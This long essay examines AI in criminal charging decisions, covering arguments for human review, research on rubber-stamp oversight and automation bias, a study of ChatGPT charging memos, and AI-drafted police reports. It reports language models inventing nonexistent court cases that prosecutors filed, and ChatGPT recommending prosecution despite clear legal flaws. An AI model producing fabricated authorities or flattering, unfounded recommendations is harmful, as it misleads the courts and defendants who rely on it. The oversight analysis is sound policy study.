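These arguments combine three grounds: someone must answer for the decision, its reasons must be open to correction, and the accused is entitled to be heard by a person. One way to see how far each ground supports this view is to consider a future system that is accurate and gives reasons.

**Someone must answer for the decision.** If the system charged Daniel without human review, the district attorney could still accept responsibility for it, much as a hospital does for its laboratory equipment. She could explain why the office bought the system and how often it makes mistakes. But if Daniel's lawyer asked why the office thought this teenager worth prosecuting, she could only read out the reasons the system generated, which nobody in the office would have weighed.

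That kind of responsibility may be enough for a laboratory test, but a charging decision often has no single correct answer, as with Holley's two tie thieves. A person should therefore make the choice and be able to defend it. This argument applies even if the machine is accurate, though it doesn't rule out a prosecutor taking the machine's advice.

Sir Colin Birss, the judge who will succeed Vos, used ChatGPT in 2023 to write part of a judgment. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), he took full personal responsibility for the text and said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. A prosecutor with ninety seconds to read a file would rarely know the case well enough to check AI's work that way.

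**Its reasons must be open to correction.** The future system weakens this argument most, because it could leave a fuller record than most busy prosecutors do. Pizarro Zúñiga wants every relevant use of AI to record the input data, the model version, its recommendation, the human review and the final decision. With that record, Daniel's lawyer could show that the recommendation relied on a report that omitted the phone call.

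The reasons on the record must also be the ones that produced the result. Vos mentions experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions. People rationalise too. The kind of test Klapper proposes for bias would help, because a court can remove the fact that supposedly mattered and see whether the answer changes.

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, fears that judges who leave research, analysis and writing to machines will lose their critical abilities, according to *AI искове, AI съдия*, a Bulgarian news report from Actualno. He warned that people may eventually be unable to tell when an answer is wrong. Someone still has to recognise bad reasons, so his warning supports keeping plenty of lawyers and judges in practice, but it doesn't show that a human must decide every shoplifting case.

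**The accused is owed a hearing by a person.** This argument depends very little on how accurate the AI is. In a 2025 ruling that Satterthwaite quotes, Pakistan's Supreme Court said that the legitimacy of justice comes from the belief "that a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". Vos similarly says that machines cannot actually show mercy. Neilson (2026), in *The AI fear keeping a chief justice up at night*, reports that Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, fears AI could one day produce fairer and more predictable outcomes than judges and still make the law "inhuman".

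Not everyone will feel this way. Vos used to say that people would never accept machines making emotional decisions about their lives, but he now concedes that some might prefer a machine that takes the emotion out. He also thinks younger people are less attached to human judges, although he cites no survey. If he is right, this argument supports a right to a human judge that each person can give up. A general ban on machine judges would need a different argument.

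The right to be heard by a person also covers only part of Daniel's case. The prosecutor never hears from him, and a judge can find probable cause on paper without him in the room. The right applies when the judge decides on his release, and it supports his claim to a lawyer who will listen to him first. It can't explain why a human must choose the charge, which has to rest mainly on the need for someone to answer for that choice.

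### The signature in eight seconds

Suppose a prosecutor approves the recommended charge in eight seconds, and a judge approves Daniel's detention just as quickly. The prosecutor couldn't explain the charge, neither has checked the reasons, and nobody has listened to Daniel. Although a human made each decision, Daniel has gained nothing on any of the three grounds.

People who want to keep these decisions human make this objection themselves. In his 2024 lecture, Vos credited it to Marc Clément, an administrative judge from Lyon. Clément had pointed out that officials can easily get around European rules against automated decisions by having a machine calculate and "advise" and a human sign a long schedule of results. Vos now predicts that a judge with 1,000 decisions to make will inevitably end up approving what the machine recommends. Satterthwaite writes of "the myth of verification",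 partly because a judge who redoes the machine's work to check it saves no time.

Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, expects a "gradual drift" in which courts first standardise their summaries and risk scores, and eventually their rulings. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice* reports her warning that a court could remain independent in form while technology it can't inspect shapes what its judges know. Lord Sales adds that the danger grows as the system improves, since people stop checking something that is usually right. An accurate system could therefore deprive people of a human decision in practice, even though its accuracy doesn't refute their claim to one.

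The best reply is that an eight-second signature violates the right. Vos asked for "material" consideration, and Pizarro Zúñiga wants human review to be "substantive, not merely formal". If a judge slept through a trial, the defendant would be entitled to a new one, but trials would still need judges. Even if the signature is careless, Daniel's lawyer can question the person who signed, and a supervisor can discipline them, although this helps only after the harm is done. Satterthwaite tells courts to work out whether and when they can verify a tool's output, and to weigh the risks of using it accordingly. A court that followed her advice would not use a tool that its judges had no time to check.

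This reply preserves the principle, but it would be expensive to carry out. Rejecting the software wouldn't give Daniel's judge more time, and first hearings were already short before generative AI. If he has a right to a person who pays attention, the state has to hire more judges, prosecutors and defenders, or bring fewer people like him to court. Satterthwaite accepts part of that expense when she insists that AI must never become an excuse to give legal aid lawyers lower priority for funding.

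These writers also do not say how much attention is enough. "Material" and "substantive" are sensible words, but a court under pressure could apply them to almost any review. In 2025 Vos asked how justice systems could resist the economic and time pressures pushing them towards machine-made decisions. In August 2026 he was still calling for a debate about where to draw the lines.

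## The third view: a human signature does not protect the accused

Some laws and official guidelines already call for "meaningful" human review, much as Vos and Pizarro Zúñiga do. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for meaningful human involvement, though none of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely.

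Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks policies that require human review can do harm. Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people are bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes. But the promise that somebody will check reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool when it should first have had to prove that the tool works. Green objects to treating a signature as evidence of safety, though he doesn't want to ban all such tools or let them decide alone.

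### A licence for untested tools

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk assessment score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court had doubts about the scores' accuracy and about due process, so it required a list of known concerns to accompany the scores and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

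Green finds this contradictory. Courts have no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence. If a score can change one, somebody has to show that it is good enough to do so, and a judge's freedom to ignore it isn't evidence of that.

A prosecutor's office could reason the same way. Suppose Daniel Pruitt's county buys software that recommends charges, and a defence lawyer asks how often it recommends too serious an offence. The district attorney truthfully replies that a prosecutor makes every decision. That doesn't answer the lawyer's question, and the office may never have to find out the answer.

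In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They add that a person whose case gets only a nominal human review can have fewer rights than a person whose case gets none, because of the loophole in European rules that Marc Clément described.

They also think the word "loop" is misleading. It suits a remotely controlled machine, whose operator reads the sensors, sends an instruction and sees what happens. Decision systems usually give their users no such feedback. A prosecutor who approves charges at an intake desk may never learn which ones later failed, so she has little chance to improve.

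*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is mostly about life choices such as careers, where AI can make a path feel freely chosen when it wasn't. In a short passage, Ji says that research on human oversight usually looks at the professional who uses the system. Ji asks instead whether the person being judged has a chance to understand and question the decision. By that standard, a prosecutor could read Daniel's file carefully and still fail him, because he has no way to tell her about the phone call.

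### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose the prosecutor has to clear 80 files in a four-hour shift, or one every three minutes. The software shows her a summary and a recommended charge, which she can accept with one click.

She sees only what the software selected. The summary says that Daniel put a tie in his jacket, walked out without paying and missed a court date two years ago. All of this is true, so she could check every sentence against the police report and find no mistake. The phone call is in the body-camera recording, but nothing prompts her to open it. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. More explanation from the software may not help. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust a recommendation more, even when it was wrong.

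Rejecting a recommendation also takes longer than accepting it. She would have to find the recording, rewrite the complaint and perhaps defend her choice. If that takes twelve extra minutes, each disagreement uses the time for four other files. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, a rule that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. The rule has a purpose, since people often override good advice. But if only disagreement needs a reason, a tired prosecutor has another incentive to agree. The office could require a reason either way, although even thirty seconds per file would take forty minutes of her shift.

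After enough clicks she may stop reading closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and keep asking for permission to continue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. These were trained people who followed bad advice even with the scan in front of them. The figure doesn't count the errors the AI prevented, so it isn't evidence that the clinicians would have done better alone.

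An override also exposes the prosecutor to blame. If she declines the case and Daniel robs someone a week later, the file will show that she rejected the software's recommendation to charge him. If she charges him and he loses his chance at a job, probably nobody will ask why she agreed with the software. This argument is based more on incentives than on experiments. A prosecutor in her second year would probably worry about blame, but a senior one with a supportive boss might not.

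Her skill may fade too. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve a machine's work get less practice doing that work themselves, and so become worse at noticing when the machine goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in 1983, calling it an irony of automation. A newcomer who has only reviewed recommendations might miss the gap in the evidence that the Albuquerque prosecutor noticed.

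Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of automation and programmers' accounts of their own work, none of which cover prosecutors. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. A charging recommendation falls between the two. It is a single proposal that a prosecutor can read in full, so their warning may apply less to it.

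When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the official with the least control. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the investigation was poor but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use.

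In Daniel's county, the district attorney chose the software, the company decided what goes into a summary, and a manager set the quota of 80 files. If the charge turns out to be unjust, all of them can say that the prosecutor clicked to approve it. One of the strongest arguments for keeping charging decisions in human hands is that somebody must answer for them. That argument is weaker when the prosecutor would be answering largely for other people's choices.

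### Proof before use

Before using a tool, the agency would have to publish a written justification under Green's proposal. It would need enough evidence that an algorithm is appropriate for this kind of decision, that the tool is accurate and fair, and that people can oversee it well enough to improve outcomes. Experiments would test that oversight, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results.

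Green's default is stricter for decisions that need a lot of individual discretion, such as charging. He would leave those decisions to people alone unless rigorous research showed that a trustworthy algorithm helped them. His model for local approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. It is less obvious who should approve a tool for an elected district attorney, who may argue that being elected already counts as voters' approval.

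Recent work on AI reaches similar conclusions about testing. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper about AI agents in companies, evaluates the person and the software together, and holds that the reviewer's success rate should be either measured or openly stated as an assumption. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who can't exercise independent judgment in practice. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently.

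Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Daniel's county could occasionally insert a recommendation for an offence that the report doesn't support, as long as someone stops it before it reaches a court. An office could also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse and employees could learn to game.

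California shows that prosecutors' offices can work with part of this rule. Its regulators require validation of any software that redacts reports for race-blind charging. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a redaction tool they had developed. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In 30 percent of a sample of 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions, an early version left in at least one detail that it should have removed. After they fixed the problems that testing revealed, the figure fell to 6.7 percent. They acknowledge that the true error rate may be higher, because they used the same reports to find the faults and to measure the result.

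The offices that used bc2 reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7 percent of reports. That rate isn't directly comparable to the test's rate, because the test used longer narratives and counted a single missed word as a failure. But the gap is a reason to doubt that an office can learn how well a tool works by waiting for busy prosecutors to notice its mistakes.

Walia and colleagues tested the redaction, which is only half of what Green asks for. A prosecutor might still guess the suspect's race, or charge no differently without knowing it. The researchers have also completed a randomised trial of how race-blind charging affects charging decisions, but their paper doesn't report the trial's results.

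### Should human decisions face the same test?

Defenders of human review can argue that catching some mistakes is better than catching none. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Defenders can also point out that prosecutors and judges don't have to pass such a test before they work without software. Yet their unaided decisions also contain systematic errors, as the research on judges reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026) shows. A rule that applies only to software could block a tool that would have helped Daniel.

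The point about human decisions is sound and should shape the test. But a tool isn't justified just because the prosecutor catches some of its mistakes, since it also changes what she would have decided by herself. Suppose the software gets 10 charges in 100 wrong, and she corrects four of them but changes two that were right, leaving eight wrong. The software helps if she would have got 12 wrong alone, but does harm if she would have got only five wrong, even though she caught four of its mistakes.

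The broadest evidence on such combinations is a review of 106 studies, which Wilson and colleagues discuss. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses in tasks that involved making a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. This supports Green's doubts, but it doesn't show that people do worse with AI than without it. If the software is better than the prosecutor, the two together could do worse than the software alone but still better than the prosecutor alone.

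The review also found that people and AI working together did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people, but better than either alone on tasks where it didn't. This is a reason to doubt that human review will work better as the software improves.

The right comparison also depends on the tool. Without video search, probably nobody in the office would hear Daniel's explanation, so a search that finds it half the time is a clear gain. A recommended charge is riskier because it can replace a judgment the prosecutor would otherwise make herself. Green's burden of proof is therefore easier to defend for charging recommendations than for search.

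An experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Prosecutors would review the same set of files with and without the software, and researchers would also score the software alone. Prosecutors would get three minutes per file, as they do at work, because half-hour reviews would reveal little about decisions made at intake. Some files would contain planted mistakes with a clear answer, such as a charge with a missing element or a report that the recording contradicts. For judgment calls, like Holley's two tie thieves, experienced prosecutors could rate the decisions without knowing which ones involved software.

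If prosecutors made fewer serious mistakes with the software than without it, their review would be worth having even if it missed many errors. If they did no better, or if they accepted most of the planted errors, the office couldn't honestly offer their approval as a safeguard. Researchers would also need to test the same prosecutors without the software a year later, because a trial of a few weeks would be too short to show any loss of skill.

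## How reliable are AI charging recommendations?

To measure how well prosecutors correct charging software, researchers first need to know how often the software is wrong on its own. The companies that sell it mostly advertise speed. ProsecutionAI promises a first draft of potential charges and says its product can "turn 1 day" of work "into 1 hour". It also says the product can help prosecutors make fairer charging decisions. *AI & Prosecution* (2025), from the Vanderbilt Project on Prosecution Policy and the Policing Project, draws on interviews with prosecutors across the United States to catalogue how they use AI now and might use it later. A district attorney can learn from the catalogue what exists, but not whether to trust a recommendation.

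The most detailed test is *Hiding in Plain Sight*, in which Rory Pulvino, Dan Sutton and J.J. Naddeo had ChatGPT write more than 140,000 memos about real arrests. Its results apply to one kind of software, but prosecutors' offices are trying others that work quite differently.

### What the software does with a police report

ChatGPT runs on a language model, which predicts text. Suppose a prosecutor pastes in the report on Daniel Pruitt and asks for a memo on whether to charge him. The model breaks the request and the report into small pieces, calculates which piece is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the memo is complete. It learned those likelihoods from a very large amount of writing, and its developer then trained it further to give the kind of answers that people rated highly.

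If the prosecutor also asks for a score, the model produces it in the same way. The prompts in *Hiding in Plain Sight* asked for the memo before the score, so the model produced the score as a continuation of the argument it had already written.

This process doesn't guarantee that the model checks each element of theft against the report. A user can instruct it to do so, and newer "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer.

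A classifier has the narrower task of picking a charge from a fixed list. Its developers take thousands of old cases, reduce each one to a set of facts, such as the value of the goods and whether there was a weapon, and attach the charge that prosecutors filed. The software learns which facts went with which charge, then picks the closest match for a new case. It can't invent a court decision because it doesn't generate text, though it also can't suggest an offence outside its list, and its training treats prosecutors' past charging decisions as correct.

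Other software only helps prosecutors choose which file to look at next. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (2026) describes one such system, which Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues developed with the state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico. That office opens about 1,800 cases a month and closes far fewer. Each week, the software ranks the open files in the intake unit and lists the 300 most likely to leave the unit within six months. It does not propose charges. It bases its predictions on records such as the type of crime, the number of days since the last activity in the case, and the assigned lawyer's workload.

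The researchers tested the software on cases from 2023 and 2024, letting it learn only from data that predated each prediction. On average, 74 percent of the listed cases left the unit in time, or about 222 of every 300. That figure includes cases that moved to another unit or in which nothing more could be done, so it doesn't measure how many crimes prosecutors solved. The test can't show that the lists help anyone. The team plans a randomised trial to find out, which is the right next step, since once staff work from a list, the cases on it may close simply because they are on it.

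The same software produces a second list of about 1,000 cases that seem least likely to progress, so that lawyers can check whether the legal time limit for prosecuting them has run out. That limit depends on the exact form of the offence, which for theft is determined by the amount taken, any violence and other aggravating facts. The database doesn't record enough detail to tell these forms apart, so the researchers calculated a shortest, an average and a longest possible limit for each type of crime. A classifier trained on that database couldn't tell the forms apart either, though choosing between them is a large part of a charging prosecutor's job.

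### The 97 percent claim from Shanghai

The best-known accuracy figure for charging software comes from China. In December 2021, the South China Morning Post reported that researchers had built and tested a system with the prosecutors' office in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. The researchers said the system could identify the charge from a description of the case with more than 97 percent accuracy. It was trained on past cases and covered eight common offences, including theft, fraud and dangerous driving. The newspaper contrasted it with System 206, an older tool that many Chinese prosecutors used to assess the strength of evidence, the grounds for an arrest and the danger a suspect posed, but not to decide on charges.

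The figure most likely means that the software chose the same charge as the one on file in 97 cases out of 100. That would be a real technical result, but it is less impressive than it sounds because a description of the facts is often enough to tell which of eight offences fits best. Drunk driving and credit card fraud, for example, involve very different facts. And if an official wrote the description after choosing the charge, the wording may reveal that choice.

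Agreement with past charges also can't show that those charges were right. One of the eight offences was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague crime that critics say the Chinese authorities use against dissent. If prosecutors had charged a hundred people with it unjustly, software would get a perfect score for repeating all hundred charges and a lower one for rejecting any of them.

If the developers trained and tested the system only on cases that prosecutors had pursued, it never had to recognise one they should have dropped. It could score a point by labelling Daniel's case "theft", which almost nobody would dispute, without addressing the prosecutor's difficult decision of whether to charge him at all. A better test would include cases that prosecutors declined or judges threw out, and would ask experienced lawyers to assess them without knowing the outcomes.

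### What ChatGPT recommended in 140,000 memos

Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo avoided part of this problem by changing the facts of a case and checking whether ChatGPT's recommendation changed too, rather than comparing its recommendations with past charges.

The researchers obtained police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City through public records requests and randomly selected 20. All 20 described arrests for low-level theft (mostly shoplifting) or drug offences. The researchers had expected to find racial bias, so they made 30 copies of each report, half with a name associated with Black men and half with a name associated with White men. Each copy also stated the suspect's race.

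They then wrote a second version of each report, adding a legal flaw. Eight of the flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency. Four were moderate and might make some of the evidence unreliable or inadmissible. The other eight were severe and undermined the whole case, for instance because the facts ruled out a necessary element of the offence.

The researchers gave ChatGPT each report with four different prompts. They asked it to assist a prosecutor in two and a defence lawyer in the other two, with one short and one detailed prompt for each role. In the detailed prompts, they asked for an analysis of the law and the facts, and a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 meant the case leaned towards dismissal or diversion, 50 meant it could go either way, and a higher score favoured prosecution. They submitted each combination of report and prompt 30 times to allow for variation in the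 answers.

The table gives approximate average scores, calculated here from the study's regression estimates for suspects with Black-associated names.

| Prompt | No added flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, defence | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |
| Detailed, prosecutor | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Short, defence | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Short, prosecutor | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |

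With the detailed defence prompt, a minor flaw lowered the score by about four points, a moderate one by about six and a severe one by about 35. Race made almost no difference. White suspects scored less than half a point higher, which wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers estimate they could have detected a gap of 1 to 2.5 points.

The prompt made a large difference. For a case with a severe flaw, the detailed defence prompt produced an average score of about 39 (a starting score of 73.9, minus 35.2), which leans against prosecution. The short prosecutor prompt produced about 60 for the same flaw, which leans towards prosecution. Those prompts differ in both the lawyer's role and their length, so comparing the two prosecutor prompts is more useful. For a badly flawed case, a prosecutor would get an average of 49 with the detailed prompt and 60 with the short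 one. A hurried prosecutor who typed the short prompt would therefore get a score more favourable to charging, and would also have the least time to notice the flaw.

Even this comparison isn't perfect. The short prompts used a score out of ten, so the 60 in the table was originally a six, and they didn't define which score meant an evenly balanced case. The short prosecutor prompt also offered only charging or dismissal, while the detailed one included diversion.

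Some of the memos are more worrying than the averages. In one report, the police stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched him and found a gram or two of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs as the result of an unlawful search, but ChatGPT recommended prosecution, citing the seriousness of the offence. In a shoplifting case, the report mentioned that the suspects had paid for the items, yet the memo for the defence lawyer listed leaving "without paying for them" as a weakness in the defence. Unlike Daniel's phone call, the crucial fact was in the report.

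### How much of this is bias?

The researchers' data support a narrower conclusion than their claim that ChatGPT has a "prosecutorial default bias" that persists even when it is helping the defence or when the police have clearly violated the Constitution.

The defence prompts told ChatGPT to predict what the prosecutor was likely to do, not to judge whether the client deserved to be prosecuted. A score of 74 could therefore be a realistic forecast that prosecutors would press ahead, which a defence lawyer would want to know. This wording might also explain why, among the severely flawed cases, the short defence prompt produced a higher score than the short prosecutor prompt. These results don't show that ChatGPT is biased towards the prosecution when defence lawyers use it.

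High scores on the unaltered reports don't prove bias either, because no human prosecutors scored the same files. A high school student caught with a marijuana vape received an average of 68.5, and someone accused of shoplifting $13 worth of goods received 70.9. Many district attorneys would dismiss or divert such cases, but others would charge them, and the prompts didn't mention any office's policy. Researchers could easily add a sentence saying that the district attorney doesn't prosecute thefts under $100 and see whether the score fell. If it didn't, voters could reasonably object that the recommendations didn't reflect the policy of the district attorney they had elected.

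Comparing flawed and unflawed versions of the same report gives better evidence, because the flaw is the main thing that changed. But a four-point drop for a minor flaw may be about right, since the researchers defined minor flaws as ones that wouldn't significantly weaken the case. The small drop for moderate flaws is more troubling, though only four reports had a moderate flaw. For severe flaws, both detailed prompts produced averages below 50, so the model did respond to the flaws, but not reliably. When a memo mentioned a legal problem, ChatGPT still recommended prosecution 36 percent of the time.

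That percentage depends on the words the researchers searched for to identify legal problems in the memos, such as "misidentified", "unconstitutional" and "weak". A memo that described an "illegal search" without using any of the listed words wouldn't have counted. The list also included "footage" and "accused", which can appear in a memo that identifies no legal problem.

The averages make ChatGPT look more dependable in one way than it would be in a prosecutor's office. The researchers averaged 30 memos for each version of a report, but a prosecutor with a stack of files will ask once and get a single memo, which may differ from the average.

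Their explanation for the model's lean towards prosecution is plausible but untested. Much of the public writing about crime comes from police and prosecutors, in reports, press releases and charging documents that assert the defendant's guilt. Defence lawyers publish much less, and a case that a prosecutor quietly drops may leave little for a model to learn from. The model's answers may also shift towards what users seem to want. But when the report had no added flaw, the detailed prosecutor prompt produced scores only about seven points higher than the defence version, so this can't explain most of the lean.

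### GPT-3.5 and its successors

All the memos came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced with far more capable models. A district attorney can therefore use the figures in the table to decide which mistakes to test for, but not to judge how today's software behaves.

The researchers expect newer models to reason better about law, and there are signs that they do. In 2025 Justice Elena Kagan of the U.S. Supreme Court praised the analysis by Claude, Anthropic's model, of a very difficult question about a defendant's right to confront witnesses, which had divided the Court twice. But Claude was given the constitutional question. A charging memo begins with a police report that may not contain the word "search", let alone mention whether the search was lawful. A model could therefore be very good at answering constitutional questions and still miss the problem in the case of the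 man handing out flyers.

Better models could also be more prone to racial bias. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 may have been too crude to pick up subtle signals such as a suspect's name. A more sensitive model might detect the unlawful search but also be influenced by the name. This is speculation, but it is a good reason to repeat the test for race with newer models, even though the first result was reassuring.

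The study would be fairly easy to repeat, and an office thinking of buying a charging tool should ask for a repeat. The new study should test the product the office plans to buy, with the instructions its staff would use, because the company may have added its own instructions and legal sources to the underlying model. Callidus, for example, advertises its product as "a Turbocharged ChatGPT for Criminal Law", and a test of ChatGPT alone wouldn't show the effect of any additions. The new study should also report how much the answers vary between runs, and ask the defence version what should happen to the client. Several experienced prosecutors should score the same files, so that the office can see whether the software is harsher than its own staff or just as harsh.

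The researchers also suggest testing instructions for the model to point out legal problems or to give no answer when it is unsure. These may work better than asking for a verdict. In the imagined office that Practice Source describes, the overnight software also lists what is missing from a file, such as a drug test that the lab hasn't returned or surveillance footage mentioned in the report that nobody has collected. A prosecutor can check an item like that in a minute, but to check a score of 74 she would have to read the whole file, which would make the score unnecessary.

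### Invented cases in Nevada County and Clayton County

Prosecutors' best-documented AI mistakes in court are of another kind. They involve legal authorities that don't exist.

In autumn 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, used AI to write or proofread papers in four felony cases, then filed them with false material. One of the cases involved a petition to release a man from jail. *California Courts Send Clear Message* (Toral, 2026) describes a brief that cited eight court decisions, of which three didn't exist and three others contained nothing like what the prosecutor claimed. When the defence found out, the office blamed "scrivener's errors", meaning slips in copying or drafting.

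An appeals court twice refused, without explanation, to sanction prosecutors over alleged AI errors in their briefs. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court overruled it and ordered the prosecutors to explain why they shouldn't be punished for what it called "apparent serial submission" of such briefs, Law360's *Calif. Justices Order Prosecutors To Explain Alleged AI Errors* reports.

In August Madison Maxwell, the prosecutor who had handled three of the four cases, gave her account in a sworn declaration. The job was her first after law school, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026). She said her supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI, although the office had no policy or training on it, and had later refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. She said she hadn't known that a language model could insert cases that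 don't exist. She also blamed brain fog from uncontrolled diabetes, and said she still couldn't tell which errors were hers and which were the software's.

Maxwell was arguing against being sanctioned, so she had a reason to blame the office. The office hadn't answered her accusations when the article appeared. But if her account is even partly true, the person who signed was new and overworked and didn't know what kind of mistake to look for.

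Days after her declaration became public, the appeals court appointed a judge to investigate and consider sanctions against the district attorney, Jesse Wilson. His office had said in February that an audit going back 18 months found no pattern of AI errors beyond the four cases. A group of more than 20 AI experts and Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit that had helped the public defender bring the matter to court, wanted a deeper investigation. The judge had not yet ruled when CBS News published the latest of these accounts, *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*. In it, Wilson's office says it has taken corrective measures and looks forward to working with the judge.

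Similarly, a prosecutor in Clayton County, Georgia, admitted using AI on a brief to the state's Supreme Court that cited at least five nonexistent cases and misrepresented several others, according to CBS News' *AI in Georgia courts raises new questions*. District Attorney Tasha Mosley apologised to the court. When CBS News reported the story in spring 2026, the prosecutor faced possible discipline and a referral to the State Bar.

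None of these reports suggests that AI chose a charge or that any defendant faced the wrong one. A brief full of invented cases can support a correct charge, so the incidents provide very little evidence about whether software can tell attempted murder from aggravated assault. The invented cases can still do serious harm, because a judge who relies on one may keep someone in jail who should be released.

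Invented citations are easy to catch because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks false AI-generated material in court filings, has counted more than 130 instances in California alone, nearly all from people other than prosecutors. Nobody could compile a similar list of excessive charges recommended by software, because an excessive charge usually looks like an ordinary one and most defendants plead guilty before anyone examines it closely. If courts hear much more about invented cases than about bad charging recommendations, that may be because bad recommendations are harder to see.

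A judge can sometimes see from the police report that a charge is wrong. In Gilbert, Arizona, an officer used Draft One to write up a domestic disturbance, and the suspect was accused of felony aggravated assault. According to ABC15, a court commissioner found no probable cause for the felony because the narrative recorded no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim. Nothing suggests that AI proposed the charge. The commissioner could reject it only because the report still contained the facts that contradicted it.

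## Can the accused find out about AI's part in a charge and contest it?

Shortly after midnight on October 29, 2026, a state trooper stopped Anthony Quidera on Interstate 10 in Phoenix, Arizona. According to the trooper's narrative, Quidera was driving at more than 100 mph in a 65 mph zone and drifting out of his lane. He smelled of alcohol, his eyes were bloodshot, and a test of his eye movements showed all six signs of impairment. He declined a breath test. The trooper found open containers on the passenger-side floor and arrested him for drink-driving.

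ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* reproduces the disclosure at the end of the narrative. According to the disclosure, an AI tool from Truleo helped generate the report, the content reflected the officer's own observations, and all the facts were "based solely on the officer's account".

The trooper's original account wasn't in the file, so Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner at the first hearing, couldn't tell whether the trooper or the software had written any particular allegation. He was therefore "unable to determine probable cause at this time" and released Quidera. He did not find that any of the allegations were false.

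Pereira and Watts's *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* reports that Fenzel said at the hearing that the case could still go forward despite the release. Quidera now faces charges, and the court set his arraignment for November 12. He didn't appear, according to a local news outlet cited in Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*.

Fenzel's order is surprising, because *Gerstein* lets a judge find probable cause on second-hand accounts. But an officer's second-hand account passes on something a colleague saw, whereas a language model can add a detail that nobody saw. Phrases like "bloodshot, watery eyes" are so common in drink-driving reports that a model could plausibly add them unprompted. There is no evidence that this happened to Quidera. Department policy required the trooper to check the draft against the body-camera footage, but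 Fenzel couldn't confirm that check from the papers he had.

Later that month Fenzel handled the Gilbert case in which he rejected a felony charge for lack of facts. The Gilbert officer's disclosure named Draft One but gave no more detail than the trooper's about how much the software wrote. This time Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanours and only gave the narrative less weight. He may have treated the cases differently because the Gilbert officer also certified reviewing the report in detail, which the trooper's disclosure didn't mention. Gilbert police told ABC15 that they knew of no other commissioner in the county making such findings. Fenzel's orders don't bind other courts, so another court could keep a defendant in jail on an identical report.

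Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office sent police a model disclosure, while admitting that it had no definitive answer about what judges wanted. In the model, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that the officer provided all the facts. This would be misleading at the end of a Draft One report, because Draft One writes the first version itself, though it could be true of software that tidies up an officer's notes. The orders also give officers a reason to hide their use of AI. Quidera went home because the trooper was open about using it, and a trooper who had kept quiet would probably have got a finding of probable cause.

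### How a recording becomes a police report

Draft One, which police in Fresno, California, also use, drafts a report by transcribing and summarising the audio from an officer's body camera (KVPR, 2025). The officer then fills in a few missing facts and submits the edited version as the official narrative, according to Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). In Gilbert, a supervisor must also approve it. Truleo's software may work differently. The disclosure in Quidera's case suggests that the program started from the trooper's own account, but neither the disclosure nor the department's statement explains how.

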